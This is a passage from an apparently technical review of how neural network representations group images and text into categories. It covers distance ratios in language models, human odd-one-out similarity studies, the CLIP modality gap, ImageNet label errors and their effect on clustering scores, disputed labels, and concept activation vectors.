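The results for familiar kinds agree with other work on trained classes. The unfamiliar kinds were more spread out, but that doesn't show that the network mixes them with anything else, because a varied category can still lie well apart from all others. The divergence of rangoli from its own blueprint can't show whether it overlaps with other categories. The cats and dogs appear to come from one online collection and the cars from another, so some of the distance between the animals and the cars could reflect how people took or selected the photographs. The same is true of the Indian and Turkish roads.

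For the text half, Ponde and her co-authors used BERT-large and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. They took 100 sentences per class, averaged the final-layer vectors of each sentence's tokens, and computed distance ratios from cosine distances:

| Pair of classes | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
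| Hateful and other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Ponde and colleagues describe a steady decline in scores from distinct to ambiguous concepts, but only GPT-OSS-20B shows it. In BERT, the pair of computer science branches scores higher than the pair of computer science and Shakespeare, although they describe a slight drop. The comparison covers only three pairs of classes and two models, and the trend depends almost entirely on the tweets.

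The academic pairs also differ in more than their concepts. The Shakespeare class consists of quotations such as "Brevity is the soul of wit", while the computer science sentences are mostly textbook definitions, so a model that responded only to style could separate them. The two technical classes share a style, but words like "encryption" and "automata" might be enough to separate them without a network. Both pairs need a word-count baseline.

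The tweets are better controlled, since they all come from one collection about the 2020 US election, but their labels are less reliable, because people often disagree about what counts as hate speech. Controlling the topic also affects the ratio. Tweets in both classes vary in candidate, hashtags, length and tone, which increases the distances within each class. One hostile word in a tweet of twenty tokens has only a twentieth of the weight in the average, although the other tokens' representations may carry some of its meaning.

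A ratio near 1 can hide classes that a flat boundary separates well, and here it is possible to estimate how well. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance. If both classes have the same spread V, measured as the mean squared distance from the class mean, a ratio of 1.012 means that the squared distance between the two means is 0.024V. How much this helps a classifier depends on how many directions the spread covers. Under normal distributions with equal spread in each direction, a boundary halfway between the means would give these results:

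| Directions that share the spread | Tweets on the correct side |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 78% |
| 500 | 96% |

The same ratio can therefore occur whether the classes barely separate or separate well. It could also be an artefact of including each tweet's zero distance to itself in the within-class average, which would give two identical classes of 100 tweets a ratio of 1.010.

A linear probe tested on held-out tweets would help settle the question, but the researchers did not run one. They say that poor separation doesn't make classification impossible, and they call their findings "indicative rather than conclusive".

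They did look for differences in the shape of the two classes. They reduced the vectors to 50 dimensions, compared the classes' covariance matrices, and repeated the comparison 1,000 times with shuffled labels. For the academic pairs, the real difference was far larger than the shuffled ones. For the tweets, it was slightly larger than chance in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.025) and not clearly larger in BERT (p = 0.130). Prefixing each tweet with an instruction to classify the text made the difference smaller. But 100 tweets are few for estimating the 1,275 separate entries of a 50-dimensional covariance matrix, so this test could easily miss a modest difference.

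The choice of layer may matter as much as the measure. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano et al., 2026) notes that tasks that use a model's vectors to represent text work best at intermediate layers. In the exam questions, the groups by subject were clearest near the input and had mostly disappeared by the second half of the model. Ponde and her co-authors tested only the final layer, which in GPT-OSS-20B serves to predict the next token. Few continuations of a tweet depend on whether an annotator would call it hateful.

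## Human judgements and other ways to divide the same data

Most of the scores so far compare a feature space with a list of labels. In such a list, every picture belongs to exactly one class and all classes are equally different, so a beagle is as different from a Samoyed as from a lorry. People's own categories can overlap, and some are more alike than others.

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found in the 1970s that people treat category membership as a matter of degree. For instance, they consider a chair a better example of furniture than a lamp.

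Rosch and her co-workers also found that people prefer to name things at one level, the *basic level*. Most people who see a photograph of a beagle say "dog", although "animal" and "beagle" are equally correct. Things in the same basic category share many properties and have similar shapes. Things in a broader category, such as furniture, have much less in common, while things in a narrower one, such as kitchen chairs, are hard to tell from other kinds of chair. ImageNet's labels are often narrower than the basic level.

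### The odd-one-out task

Researchers can avoid choosing a list by asking people to compare objects instead of naming them. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. Two objects count as similar if people often pick the third object as the odd one out, whatever it is.

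Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, used 1.46 million odd-one-out choices that 5,301 people made from sets of three pictures. The pictures came from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each triplet, the researchers computed the cosine similarity of every pair of activation vectors and counted the picture outside the most similar pair as the network's choice. Random guessing would match the human choice a third of the time, and the highest possible accuracy is about 67.2% because people often disagree about the same triplet.

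A network could have perfect clusters and still do badly on this task. The objects in THINGS fall into 27 broad categories, such as animals and food. If these were equally large, 89% of random triplets would contain three different categories. Suppose a network had one tight cluster for each category, and the clusters were evenly spaced. If people always paired objects from the same category, the network would be right when two of the three objects shared a category, but it could only guess at the rest, so its accuracy would be about 40%. The task therefore mostly tests how categories are arranged relative to each other.

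### What raises agreement with people

A network that classifies images more accurately doesn't necessarily match human similarity judgements more closely. Across the networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of only 0.10 with how often a network picked the same odd one out of three images as people did. ImageNet accuracy did predict success on a second set of triplets, in which the superclasses of CIFAR-100, rather than human choices, determined the right answer.

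Architecture and size made almost no difference to how closely networks agreed with people, but the training task did. SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which both train networks to represent different photographs differently, agreed with people more than VICReg did, although VICReg does better on ImageNet. Networks trained on captioned images, or on much larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, also agreed with people more. More data of the same kind may not help much, since captioned collections of 400 million to 6.6 billion images gave similar results. Networks trained on EcoSet, a collection meant to bring networks closer to human perception, agreed with people less than those trained on ImageNet.

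The main findings also held for two smaller datasets, in which people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. However, agreement varied between concepts. Networks represented animals and food fairly well, but many failed on objects related to sport or royalty.

### Similar choices for different reasons

A person and a network can pick the same odd one out for different reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, tried to identify those reasons for the image classifier VGG-16. They used 4.7 million human choices and 20 million choices computed from the activations of the network's last hidden layer. For each set, they fitted a small number of dimensions that predict the choices, giving every object a score of zero or more on each. This produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the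 network.

Two raters, who did not know where each dimension came from, looked at the pictures that scored highest on it and judged whether it was semantic, such as "food-related", visual, such as "round" or "green", or a mixture. Most of the dimensions from people were semantic. Many more of the network's dimensions were visual or mixed, and the same was true of four other networks, though less so for one trained on captions.

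People and VGG-16 seem to agree fairly well overall. Their similarity tables had a correlation of 0.55, and a few individual dimensions matched with correlations of up to 0.80. But even matched dimensions could differ in meaning. On the animal dimension, for example, VGG-16 scored some animals very low and scored cages and mesh high. What looks like a group of animals in VGG-16 may therefore be partly a group of textures.

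People might have compared the objects while the network processed the whole image, including the background. Mahner and colleagues checked this by asking one group to attend to the object and another to the entire image. The instruction made no detectable difference to their choices on 300 triplets.

### Training on properties and human choices

Class names give a network no information about which classes are alike. In the usual coding, each name is a list of zeros with a single 1, so every pair of names is √2 apart. Lists of properties can show which classes are alike. If "dog" is coded as fur, four legs and barking, "cat" as fur, four legs and meowing, and "lorry" as wheels, an engine and a cab, then dogs are √2 ≈ 1.41 from cats and √6 ≈ 2.45 from lorries.

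*Categories vs Semantic Features* (Suresh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained two AlexNet networks on the same 330,000 photographs of 86 categories, one to output the category and the other to output all of its properties. Their feature spaces differed throughout the network. The feature space of the network trained on properties matched human similarities better and better predicted people's choices in a three-way comparison task. Part of this advantage is built in, because the property lists came from human norms and already reflect that cats resemble dogs.

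Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, went further and trained on human choices. They first fitted a transformation of a large image model's activations to the THINGS choices. This "teacher" then estimated how people would answer new triplets of ImageNet photographs, and the researchers fine-tuned other networks to give similar answers. To test the result, they collected new human choices at three levels of abstraction:

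| Triplets | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before this training, a supervised vision transformer scored 36% on the broad triplets, barely above chance, while a larger one scored 94% at category boundaries. Evenly spaced class means would produce this pattern, but so would many other arrangements that differ from the human one. The networks could score higher than the rate at which people agreed with each other because the right answer was the majority's choice, which individuals often don't pick.

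The small differences in the table are less reliable than the large ones. At category boundaries, for example, the paper reports a slight improvement for its largest classifier, but the accuracies it gives for that network fall from 93.67% to 93.24%.

The training moved whole categories. In one classifier, lizards had been close to some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background, and afterwards they were close to other animals. The training also helped with ordinary classification, improving accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons when the networks had only one labelled example per class. These results show that networks can learn a more human arrangement from a modest number of human choices, and that standard training had not produced it.

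### One set of pictures, several divisions

Even a perfect record of human similarity judgements would not determine a single way to divide a collection. People could group a photograph of someone playing the violin in a restaurant with other violinists, other restaurants or other cheerful scenes, depending on why they are sorting.

Kwon, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria*, let the user state the purpose in words. A model that handles both images and text first describes each picture with that criterion in mind. A language model then reduces the descriptions to a chosen number of group names and assigns every picture to one. The researchers compared the groups with labels for each criterion, and did the same for SCAN, an earlier clustering method that takes no instructions:

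| Pictures | Criterion | Groups | Accuracy with the criterion | Accuracy of SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People doing things | Action | 40 | 77.4% | 39.7% |
| People doing things | Place | 10 | 82.2% | 35.9% |
| People doing things | Mood | 4 | 79.3% | 25.0% |
| Musicians | Instrument | 7 | 96.4% | 63.2% |
| Musicians | Instrument | 2 (brass, string) | 97.7% | 85.0% |
| Musicians | Place | 2 (indoors, outdoors) | 91.4% | 51.2% |

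People can naturally divide the same photographs in several ways, and clusters that match one division can score poorly against another. Suppose 1,200 photographs show four actions in three places, with 100 photographs for each combination. Clusters that match the places perfectly have an ARI of 1 with the place labels and −0.002 with the action labels. A researcher who had only the action labels would conclude that the clusters didn't match any human concept.

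These groups came from written descriptions, however, so the experiment doesn't show that any single feature space contains all of them. Groups based on colour did appear in feature spaces when Lowe and his co-authors clustered photographs of house numbers. Like the colour groups, the denoiser's clusters by the gist of a scene are ones that people can recognise but no dataset lists.

The problem with this argument is that if a match with any human concept counts as success, failure becomes almost impossible, because people can usually name a cluster once they have seen it. Trying many lists of labels causes the same problem. With 20 independent lists that have nothing to do with the clusters, the probability that at least one passes a 5% significance test is 64%. As with levels of granularity, researchers need to choose the criteria in advance or confirm them on new pictures.

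### Images on one side, captions on the other

Sometimes the strongest division is by the form of the input, such as image or text, rather than its content. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has one network for images and another for text. Both produce vectors of length 1 in a shared feature space, and training pushes each image's vector to be more similar to its own caption's vector than to those of other captions. One would expect this to place a photograph of a dog near the words "a photo of a dog".

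Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, took 5,000 photographs with their captions and found all the images in one region of the feature space and all the captions in another. The centres were 0.82 apart. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions. If these averages describe the same vectors, the average similarity between an image and a random caption is only about 0.15, so two unrelated photographs are usually closer to each other than either is to a caption.

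Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the practical effect in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*. They used CLIP to search a collection of texts, then replaced a growing share of the texts with screenshots of the same words. Although the content stayed the same, the quality of the results, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.22 when every document was text to 0.02 when 99% were screenshots, then rose to 0.36 when all of them were. In the mixed collection, the few remaining texts ranked first whether or not they were relevant, because the query was also text.

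Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues found one even in untrained models, because a network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone and two networks have different cones. In their view, training preserves this gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a test that removed the suspected causes, including the different starting points. A gap still appeared, which the paper attributes to the contrastive training itself. In *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024), Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a gap emerge when training started without one. They attribute it to an imbalance of information, since a caption mentions only a little of what a picture shows.

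An experiment with handwritten digits shows that the two sides need not differ in content. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) trained two image networks with identical starting weights on altered copies of the same digits. The outcome depended on the *temperature*, a constant that divides the similarities in the loss. A linear probe always identified which network a vector came from at low temperatures, but did no better than chance at high ones.

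Imbalanced captions can't explain a gap between two sets of digits, though they may well enlarge the one in CLIP.

Mager and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs. When they used the usual loss, a probe could then distinguish images from captions with 99.98% accuracy. Their modified loss sometimes compares images with other images and captions with other captions, so keeping images and captions apart no longer lowers the loss. When half the comparisons were of this new kind, the probe's accuracy fell to 54%. Closing the gap between images and captions did not reliably improve the categories. Probes identified the objects in the photographs more accurately, but the model's accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures from class names alone fell from 51.9% to 46.3%. When only 1% of the comparisons were of the new kind, that accuracy was 54.0%.

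Activations in multilingual language models can be similarly divided by language. To continue a German sentence, a model has to represent that the sentence is German, whatever it is about. If this information affects the activations strongly, a German sentence about dogs lies closer to German sentences about tax than to its English translation. Clustering the whole collection would then recover the languages but match the topics poorly, even if the sentences within each language were neatly grouped by topic. This is easy to test with translated sentences, because each one has a counterpart with the same meaning in another language.

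### Does a projection recover the category or impose it?

In all these cases, the wanted category may still be in the activations, and a suitable projection could bring it out. For the cats and dogs on their two parallel lines, multiplying the height by 100 raises the distance ratio from 1.08 to about 30. But the same operation can also create groups that were never there, so it matters how someone chooses the projection.

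The safest way to divide the data uses no category labels. Li and colleagues subtracted the average image vector from every image and the average text vector from every text. This removed most of the penalty for mixing screenshots with texts, and it raised the quality score by up to 0.26 on a broader test of mixed search. The procedure used only whether each document was an image or a text, so it can't have introduced the match in meaning.

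Schrodi and colleagues report that simple corrections of this kind close the gap without improving performance, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) mentions experiments in which such corrections made performance worse. The difference in tasks may explain much of the disagreement. If all the candidates in a search are images, subtracting one vector from each lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged, apart from the effect of rescaling the vectors. In a collection of both images and texts, the subtraction removes an advantage that only the texts had.

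A shift cannot remove a difference in how images and texts arrange their categories. Schrodi and colleagues took 100 classes at a time and ranked each class's neighbours, once among the images and once among the texts. They measured the disagreement between the two rankings on a scale where 0 means the same order and unrelated orders average 0.5. The disagreement in CLIP was about 0.5.

A projection fitted to human answers calls for more suspicion. The last hidden layer of VGG-16 has 4,096 activations, more than the 1,854 objects in THINGS. With one picture per object, a linear transformation can generally move the points to any positions, including 27 tight clusters with randomly chosen members, so such a projection needs a test on new data, as a probe does.

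In their 2022 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation to human choices about some objects, with a penalty on large weights, and tested it on choices about other objects. Holding back only some of the triplets wouldn't have been enough, because the same objects appear in the others. The best networks reached 60 to 61.5% accuracy, about four fifths of the way from chance to the ceiling. The same transformation improved agreement on the two datasets in which people had arranged pictures on a screen. The networks' activations therefore contain a good deal of information about how people judge similarity.

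However, as with a linear probe, the original distances may still follow something else, so it helps to know how much the fitted space differs from the original. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes a later version of the method that adds a term to the loss to preserve the local similarities of the original space.

One projection may not be enough for all human categories either. In *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*, Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025) predicted how similar people find the members of a category by *pruning* a network, which means keeping some of its features unchanged and discarding the rest. In earlier work they cite, keeping only 20% of the units in a late layer of VGG-19 raised the explained variance for animals from 0.61 to 0.75 on comparisons not used to select the units. In their own experiments with animals,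 fruits, vegetables, furniture and means of transport, different categories required different features, which spanned different subspaces. Even within a category, the best features for comparing very similar objects differed from the best ones for comparing dissimilar objects.

With a separate projection for every category, almost any list of concepts might seem to fit the network. A stricter test would fit a projection that separates animals from objects using only some kinds of each, such as dogs, birds, chairs and lorries, then check whether kinds left out of the fitting, such as frogs and violins, fall on the correct sides. A random division would fail this test on average, because a picture of a frog contains no information about which side frogs were assigned to.

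## Wrong, ambiguous and disputed labels

Testing a projection on new objects prevents overfitting, but the test still assumes that the labels of those objects are right. Labels can fail in four ways:

- *Plain errors.* The picture doesn't show the thing that the label names. ImageNet has a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car".
- *Several correct labels.* A photograph shows a desk, a monitor and a keyboard. ImageNet has a class for each, but records only one label.
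- *Overlapping classes.* Two classes cover the same things, such as "laptop" and "notebook", or one contains the other, as "mushroom" contains "agaric".
- *Disputed categories.* Informed people disagree about what belongs in the category. Hate speech is an example.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, trace many of ImageNet's faults to how it was built. Automated tools collected pictures from the web for each class. Crowd workers then saw a picture with one class name and its definition, and judged whether the object was there. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point out in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that a label may look plausible on its own but wrong beside the alternatives, which the workers never saw.

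The class definitions were also a problem. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but ImageNet's pictures for that class show sunglasses, which already have their own class. The class "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, South American wildcats and tigers.

Kisel and colleagues hired a specialist to check ImageNet's validation labels for the weasel family. The specialist confirmed 68% of the labels for minks, 44% for weasels, 32% for polecats and 2% (one image) for black-footed ferrets. Most of the other images labeled "black-footed ferret" showed domestic ferrets, for which ImageNet has no class. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) reviewed all 269 of ImageNet's wild-animal classes with ecologists. They judged 11.5% of the classes to be unclearly defined and 11.9% to overlap with others.

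### How many ImageNet labels are wrong

Estimates for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images range from 6% to 20%, mostly because the audits checked different images and counted different things as errors.

The 6% comes from Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used the predictions of a ResNet-50 to flag 5,440 images whose labels looked doubtful. Five crowd workers then reviewed each image and chose the given label, the network's alternative, both or neither. An image counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the given label alone, and 2,916 images met this criterion. A majority chose the alternative for 1,428 of them, both for 597 and neither for 293. No answer had a majority for the remaining 598.

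This method misses errors in images that the network didn't flag. Experts checked about 1,900 flagged and unflagged images, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with the crowd workers' five. They counted 16% of the unflagged images as errors, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. However, in more than half of those images, both labels were correct. If such images aren't counted as errors, the experts' figures give about 9% for the whole set.

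Beyer and colleagues used six networks to propose labels. They kept the original label when all six networks agreed with it, and sent the other 24,889 images to human raters. Five raters judged each proposed label, seeing up to eight proposals side by side. In the final data, 3,163 images have no label, and another 4,531 (9%) have new labels that don't include the original.

The most thorough audit is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Seven trained annotators reviewed all 50,000 images in groups of related classes, revising the class definitions as they found problems. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues report that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any ImageNet class.

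The audits disagree much more about how many images have several correct labels. Beyer and colleagues put the share at 15% of the validation set. According to Kisel and colleagues, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) put it at over 21%, after non-experts checked networks' suggestions for a fifth of the set. Volkov and colleagues report 33.3%. They first asked annotators to label every object, but the result depended on how hard each person looked. They then limited the task to objects that stand out immediately, so the 33.3% depends on that instruction.

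Correcting labels is evidently difficult too. Kisel and colleagues compared the earlier audits and found that 57% of the validation images appeared in more than one audit, but the audits' labels matched for only 33%. Where the labels matched, the original label was correct for nearly 94% of the images.

Some other datasets have far fewer wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed label errors in 0.15% of MNIST's test images and 0.54% of CIFAR-10's, too few to affect most results about grouping. They also confirmed errors in 5.85% of CIFAR-100's. All three figures are lower bounds.

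### What wrong labels do to the scores

Suppose a layer puts ten equally large classes into ten perfect groups, but 6% of the labels have moved at random to other classes. Two neighbours carry the same label if both labels are right, or if both are wrong in the same way. The neighbour agreement is therefore

0.94² + 9 × (0.06/9)² = 0.884.

For the ARI, 10% of all pairs share a cluster and 10% share a label. The pairs that share both make up 0.10 × 0.884 = 8.84%, and chance alone would give 1%. Therefore

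ARI = (0.0884 − 0.01) / (0.10 − 0.01) = 0.87.

A perfect layer would lose more than a tenth of its score through bad labels. Other faults have a similar effect on the total but a different effect on individual classes:

| Labels for ten perfect groups | Neighbour agreement | ARI | Neighbour agreement in the worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6% moved at random | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
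| 6% moved, all between two similar classes | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| All correct, but two classes mean the same and share one group | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

In the third row, two classes have swapped 30% of their labels. The overall scores are higher than with random errors, but neighbour agreement within the two classes is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, close to the 0.50 of a complete mixture. A researcher who compared the classes pair by pair would wrongly conclude that the network barely separates these two.

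Systematic errors also distort the relations between categories. Random errors move the mean of every labelled class about 7% of the way towards the overall mean, so the distances keep their order. The 30% swap shortens the distance between the two class means by 60%. Annotators mostly confuse similar things, such as polecats and ferrets, so their errors can make similar categories look closer together than they are in the network's feature space. This would inflate the measured match with human similarity judgements.

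Grouping scores can't detect that a whole class has the wrong name. For example, all the validation pictures in ImageNet's class "canoe" show kayaks. They may well form a tight group, but that wouldn't show that the network groups canoes together.

Duplicate images are the clearest evidence that labels can cause a low score. The validation set contains 797 pixel-for-pixel copies of training images that have different labels from the originals. A network has to give identical images identical activations, so these pairs count as failures of neighbour agreement whatever the network does.

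If two classes mean the same thing, researchers can merge them. If pictures have several correct labels, researchers can count neighbours as agreeing when they share at least one. This looser rule makes chance agreement more likely, so the control with shuffled labels must use it too.

Another option is to crop the images. Volkov and colleagues produced 38,628 crops that each contain one annotated object, but cropping changes the picture. When they classified each picture from its 11 nearest neighbours in the feature space of DINOv3, a successor to the self-supervised DINO, accuracy fell from 87.8% on whole images to 74.4% on the crops.

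The same test suggests that correcting ImageNet's labels makes only a small difference to DINOv3's overall accuracy. On images with at least one valid class, accuracy was 86.5% with the original labels and 87.7% with the new ones. But among images with a single correct label, accuracy was 94.1% where the old and new labels agreed and 35.9% where they differed. The images where they differed may be hard to recognise. Their neighbours' labels may also contain the same mistakes, since those labels presumably came from the training set, which the annotators didn't correct.

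### When the network learns the errors

Wrong labels in the training set can change the feature space. Suppose 1,000 training pictures show frogs, but 60 of them have random other labels. At first, the network gives "frog" the same probability p for all 1,000 pictures. With cross-entropy loss, each picture labelled "frog" pushes the frog score up with a strength of 1 − p, and each mislabelled one pushes it down with a strength of p. With ten classes, p starts at about 0.1, so the total upward push is 940 × 0.9 = 846 and the total downward push is 60 × 0.1 = 6. The two balance only when p reaches 0.94.

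By then, the network classifies all 1,000 pictures as frogs, including the 60 with wrong labels. To reduce the loss further, it has to distinguish those 60 from the rest. Because their labels are random, it can do this only by memorising details of the individual pictures. Real training is less tidy, but it tends to follow this order. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained with meaningless labels first grouped pictures by kind and later by label.

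Once the network has memorised the 60 exceptions, a frog labelled "lorry" may lie among the lorries in the last layer. If the training images have collapsed completely onto their recorded labels, the neighbour agreement is 1 when measured with those labels, errors included, and 0.88 with the correct ones. A researcher who corrected the labels after training would therefore see the score fall, although the new labels are better.

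*Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen et al., 2022) describes how memorised errors disturb neural collapse. The usual theory assumes that a network can place each training image anywhere in feature space. This paper assumes less flexibility, so moving a frog mislabelled as a lorry towards the lorries also affects other images. The classes then spread out, which the paper calls dilation. The paper also uses this model to explain why *label smoothing* helps. This common technique trains the network towards, say, 90% confidence in the recorded label instead of 100%, which reduces the benefit of fitting a wrong label exactly.

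A network can learn systematic errors without memorising them, because they follow a pattern that it can also apply to new images. Beyer and colleagues found this with pictures that have several correct labels. More than three quarters of the pictures with a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A program that chose one of the correct labels at random would match ImageNet's "desktop computer" label 29.9% of the time, whereas two strong classifiers matched it 71.1% of the time. The classifiers had apparently learned which kinds of picture ImageNet's makers had collected under each name. If pictures of monitors and desktop computers form separate groups in such a network, the groups may therefore reflect the search terms used to build the dataset.

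Northcutt and colleagues report a similar effect for plain errors. They ranked 34 networks on the 1,428 ImageNet pictures with a clear correction. NASNet, a large network, came first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. They suggest that small networks are less able to learn the pattern of errors, or that engineers chose the designs of newer networks by their accuracy on the original labels.

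However, the ranking on corrected labels favours networks that resemble ResNet-50, because a picture counted as correctable only if the workers preferred the alternative that came from ResNet-50's predictions. ResNet-50 itself rose to second place, and ResNet-18 has a similar design. The researchers saw the same trend among 13 CIFAR-10 networks, but only 18 pictures in that dataset had a clear correction. On the full ImageNet validation set, correcting the labels left the ranking largely unchanged.

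### Cleaning labels with a network

Networks can find many wrong labels in a dataset, and using one to correct them takes less work than checking by hand. But if researchers then use the corrected labels to test the same network's feature space, the test is circular.

Suppose all the labels for ten classes are correct, but a network puts 80% of the pictures in the right group and scatters the others evenly over the remaining nine. Its neighbour agreement is 0.8² + 9 × (0.2/9)² ≈ 0.64. If a researcher then deletes every picture whose label differs from those of most of its neighbours, assuming it is mislabelled, the agreement rises to 1, even though every deleted label was correct.

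Wang and colleagues use ImageNet's labels to show that their self-supervised clusters are good, and suggest using the clusters to find mislabelled images. They didn't correct any labels, so their scores are not circular. But if someone used the clusters to correct ImageNet, the corrected labels would no longer be independent evidence that the clusters are good.

The same objection partly applies to the audits of ImageNet. Beyer and colleagues kept 25,111 labels because six networks agreed with them, so any mistakes the networks had learned from the training set stayed in. Northcutt's experts showed that this can happen when they found a label that didn't fit at all on 6.9% of the images that ResNet-50 had not flagged.

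Volkov and colleagues had people check every image, but the annotators could see networks' suggestions. The suggestions seem to have helped. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles text and images, disagreed with the annotators on a set of hard images, the annotators accepted or partly adopted its answer in about half the cases. The researchers acknowledge that suggestions may also influence people's choices. Their new labels raised the measured accuracy of chatbots like GPT-4o by 5 to 6 percentage points, compared with at most 1.2 for networks in the supervised group. They attribute the difference to the chatbots' weaker dependence on ImageNet's training labels. This is plausible, but some of the gain might come from similar models' suggestions influencing the annotators.

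Their estimates for datasets derived from ImageNet depend more directly on networks. They took pictures on which two models gave the same answer and counted how often that answer differed from the label. The rate was 4.7% for ImageNet, using the new labels, and 13.4% for a collection of sketches. They attribute the difference to wrong labels in the sketches, assuming that the models make mistakes equally often on both datasets. But every model they tested did worse on drawings, toys and other stylised depictions, so some of the 13.4% is probably due to the models' mistakes.

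Researchers can limit the circularity by cleaning the labels with a different network from the one they test. This only partly helps, because networks trained on the same data share many errors. A better safeguard is to have people check a random sample of the unflagged images without seeing any predictions. Reporting scores for both the original and the cleaned labels would show how much the result depends on the cleaning.

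### Categories people disagree about

Ponde and colleagues note that even trained annotators systematically disagree about hate speech. Nobody can settle whether a tweet is hateful the way a specialist can often settle whether an animal is a mink.

Most datasets reduce such disagreement to one label. Beyer and colleagues used a statistical method that estimates each rater's error rate and turns the five answers into a yes or a no. That makes sense for a feather boa, where some raters are right and others wrong, but for a disputed category it discards the disagreement.

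The alternative is to keep the answers as a distribution. If seven out of ten annotators call a tweet hateful, its label is 0.7. Neighbour agreement can then be the probability that an annotator of one tweet and an annotator of its neighbour give the same answer. If the two tweets have labels p and q, this probability is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Two tweets labelled 0.7 score 0.58. Two annotators who read the same tweet would also agree only 58% of the time, so 0.58 is a fairer standard for the network than 1.

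A disputed category need not form clusters even in a layer that represents people's opinions perfectly. Suppose the shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a layer places each tweet on a line at exactly its share. There is no gap in the line, so a search for density peaks would not find two groups. The other scores depend on how the dataset's makers turned opinions into labels:

| Source of each tweet's label | Neighbour agreement | Distance ratio |
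|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen annotator | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| The majority of a large number of annotators | almost 1 | 3 |

Such a category should show a gradual change from tweets that nearly everyone accepts to tweets that nearly everyone calls hateful. A suitable test is whether the share of annotators who call a tweet hateful is close to the average share for its neighbours, or whether a linear model can predict the shares for new tweets. If most tweets are uncontroversial, they may still form two dense regions with few tweets between them. The test needs enough annotators per tweet, because with only five, the measured share for an evenly disputed tweet has a standard error of 0.22.

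People can disagree about a picture's label even when the category itself isn't disputed. The weasel specialist could not decide on a label for 30% of the pictures in the "mink" class, often because they were blurred or the animal's distinguishing features were hidden. In those cases the animal either is or isn't a mink, and a distribution of answers describes how uncertain people are about it. People can also agree on a wrong label. Kisel and colleagues found that crowd workers tend to make the same mistakes, which a majority vote can't correct.

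An average can also hide two clear but different categories. Suppose half the annotators always count insults against politicians as hate speech and the other half never do. These tweets all get a share of 0.5, as if every annotator were unsure. Researchers can detect the split only if the dataset records which annotator gave which answer. They can then score the layer separately against each group's labels, and it may match one group's category much better than the other's.

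## Explanation methods that rely on grouping

Engineers who want to explain a network's decisions often need concepts that the network was never trained to name, such as "striped" or "wheel". They can collect examples of a concept or take them from another dataset that labels it. They can also use an algorithm to find groups of activations, then name the groups themselves. In both cases, the explanation depends on how the layer arranges the concept's activations, and different methods assume different arrangements.

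### A direction for "striped"

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the *concept activation vector* (CAV). To test whether stripes matter to a classifier that recognises zebras, a researcher goes through four steps:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. Thirty pictures of a concept are sometimes enough.
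2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, compute whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's zebra score.

The quantity in the last step is S = ∇h(a) · v, where a is the photograph's activation vector, h(a) is the zebra score and v is the CAV. The result, called the TCAV score, is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

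Kim and her co-authors checked TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could also test another way. They added written captions to pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks on them, varying how reliable the captions were. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions, which showed how much it relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely matched these results.

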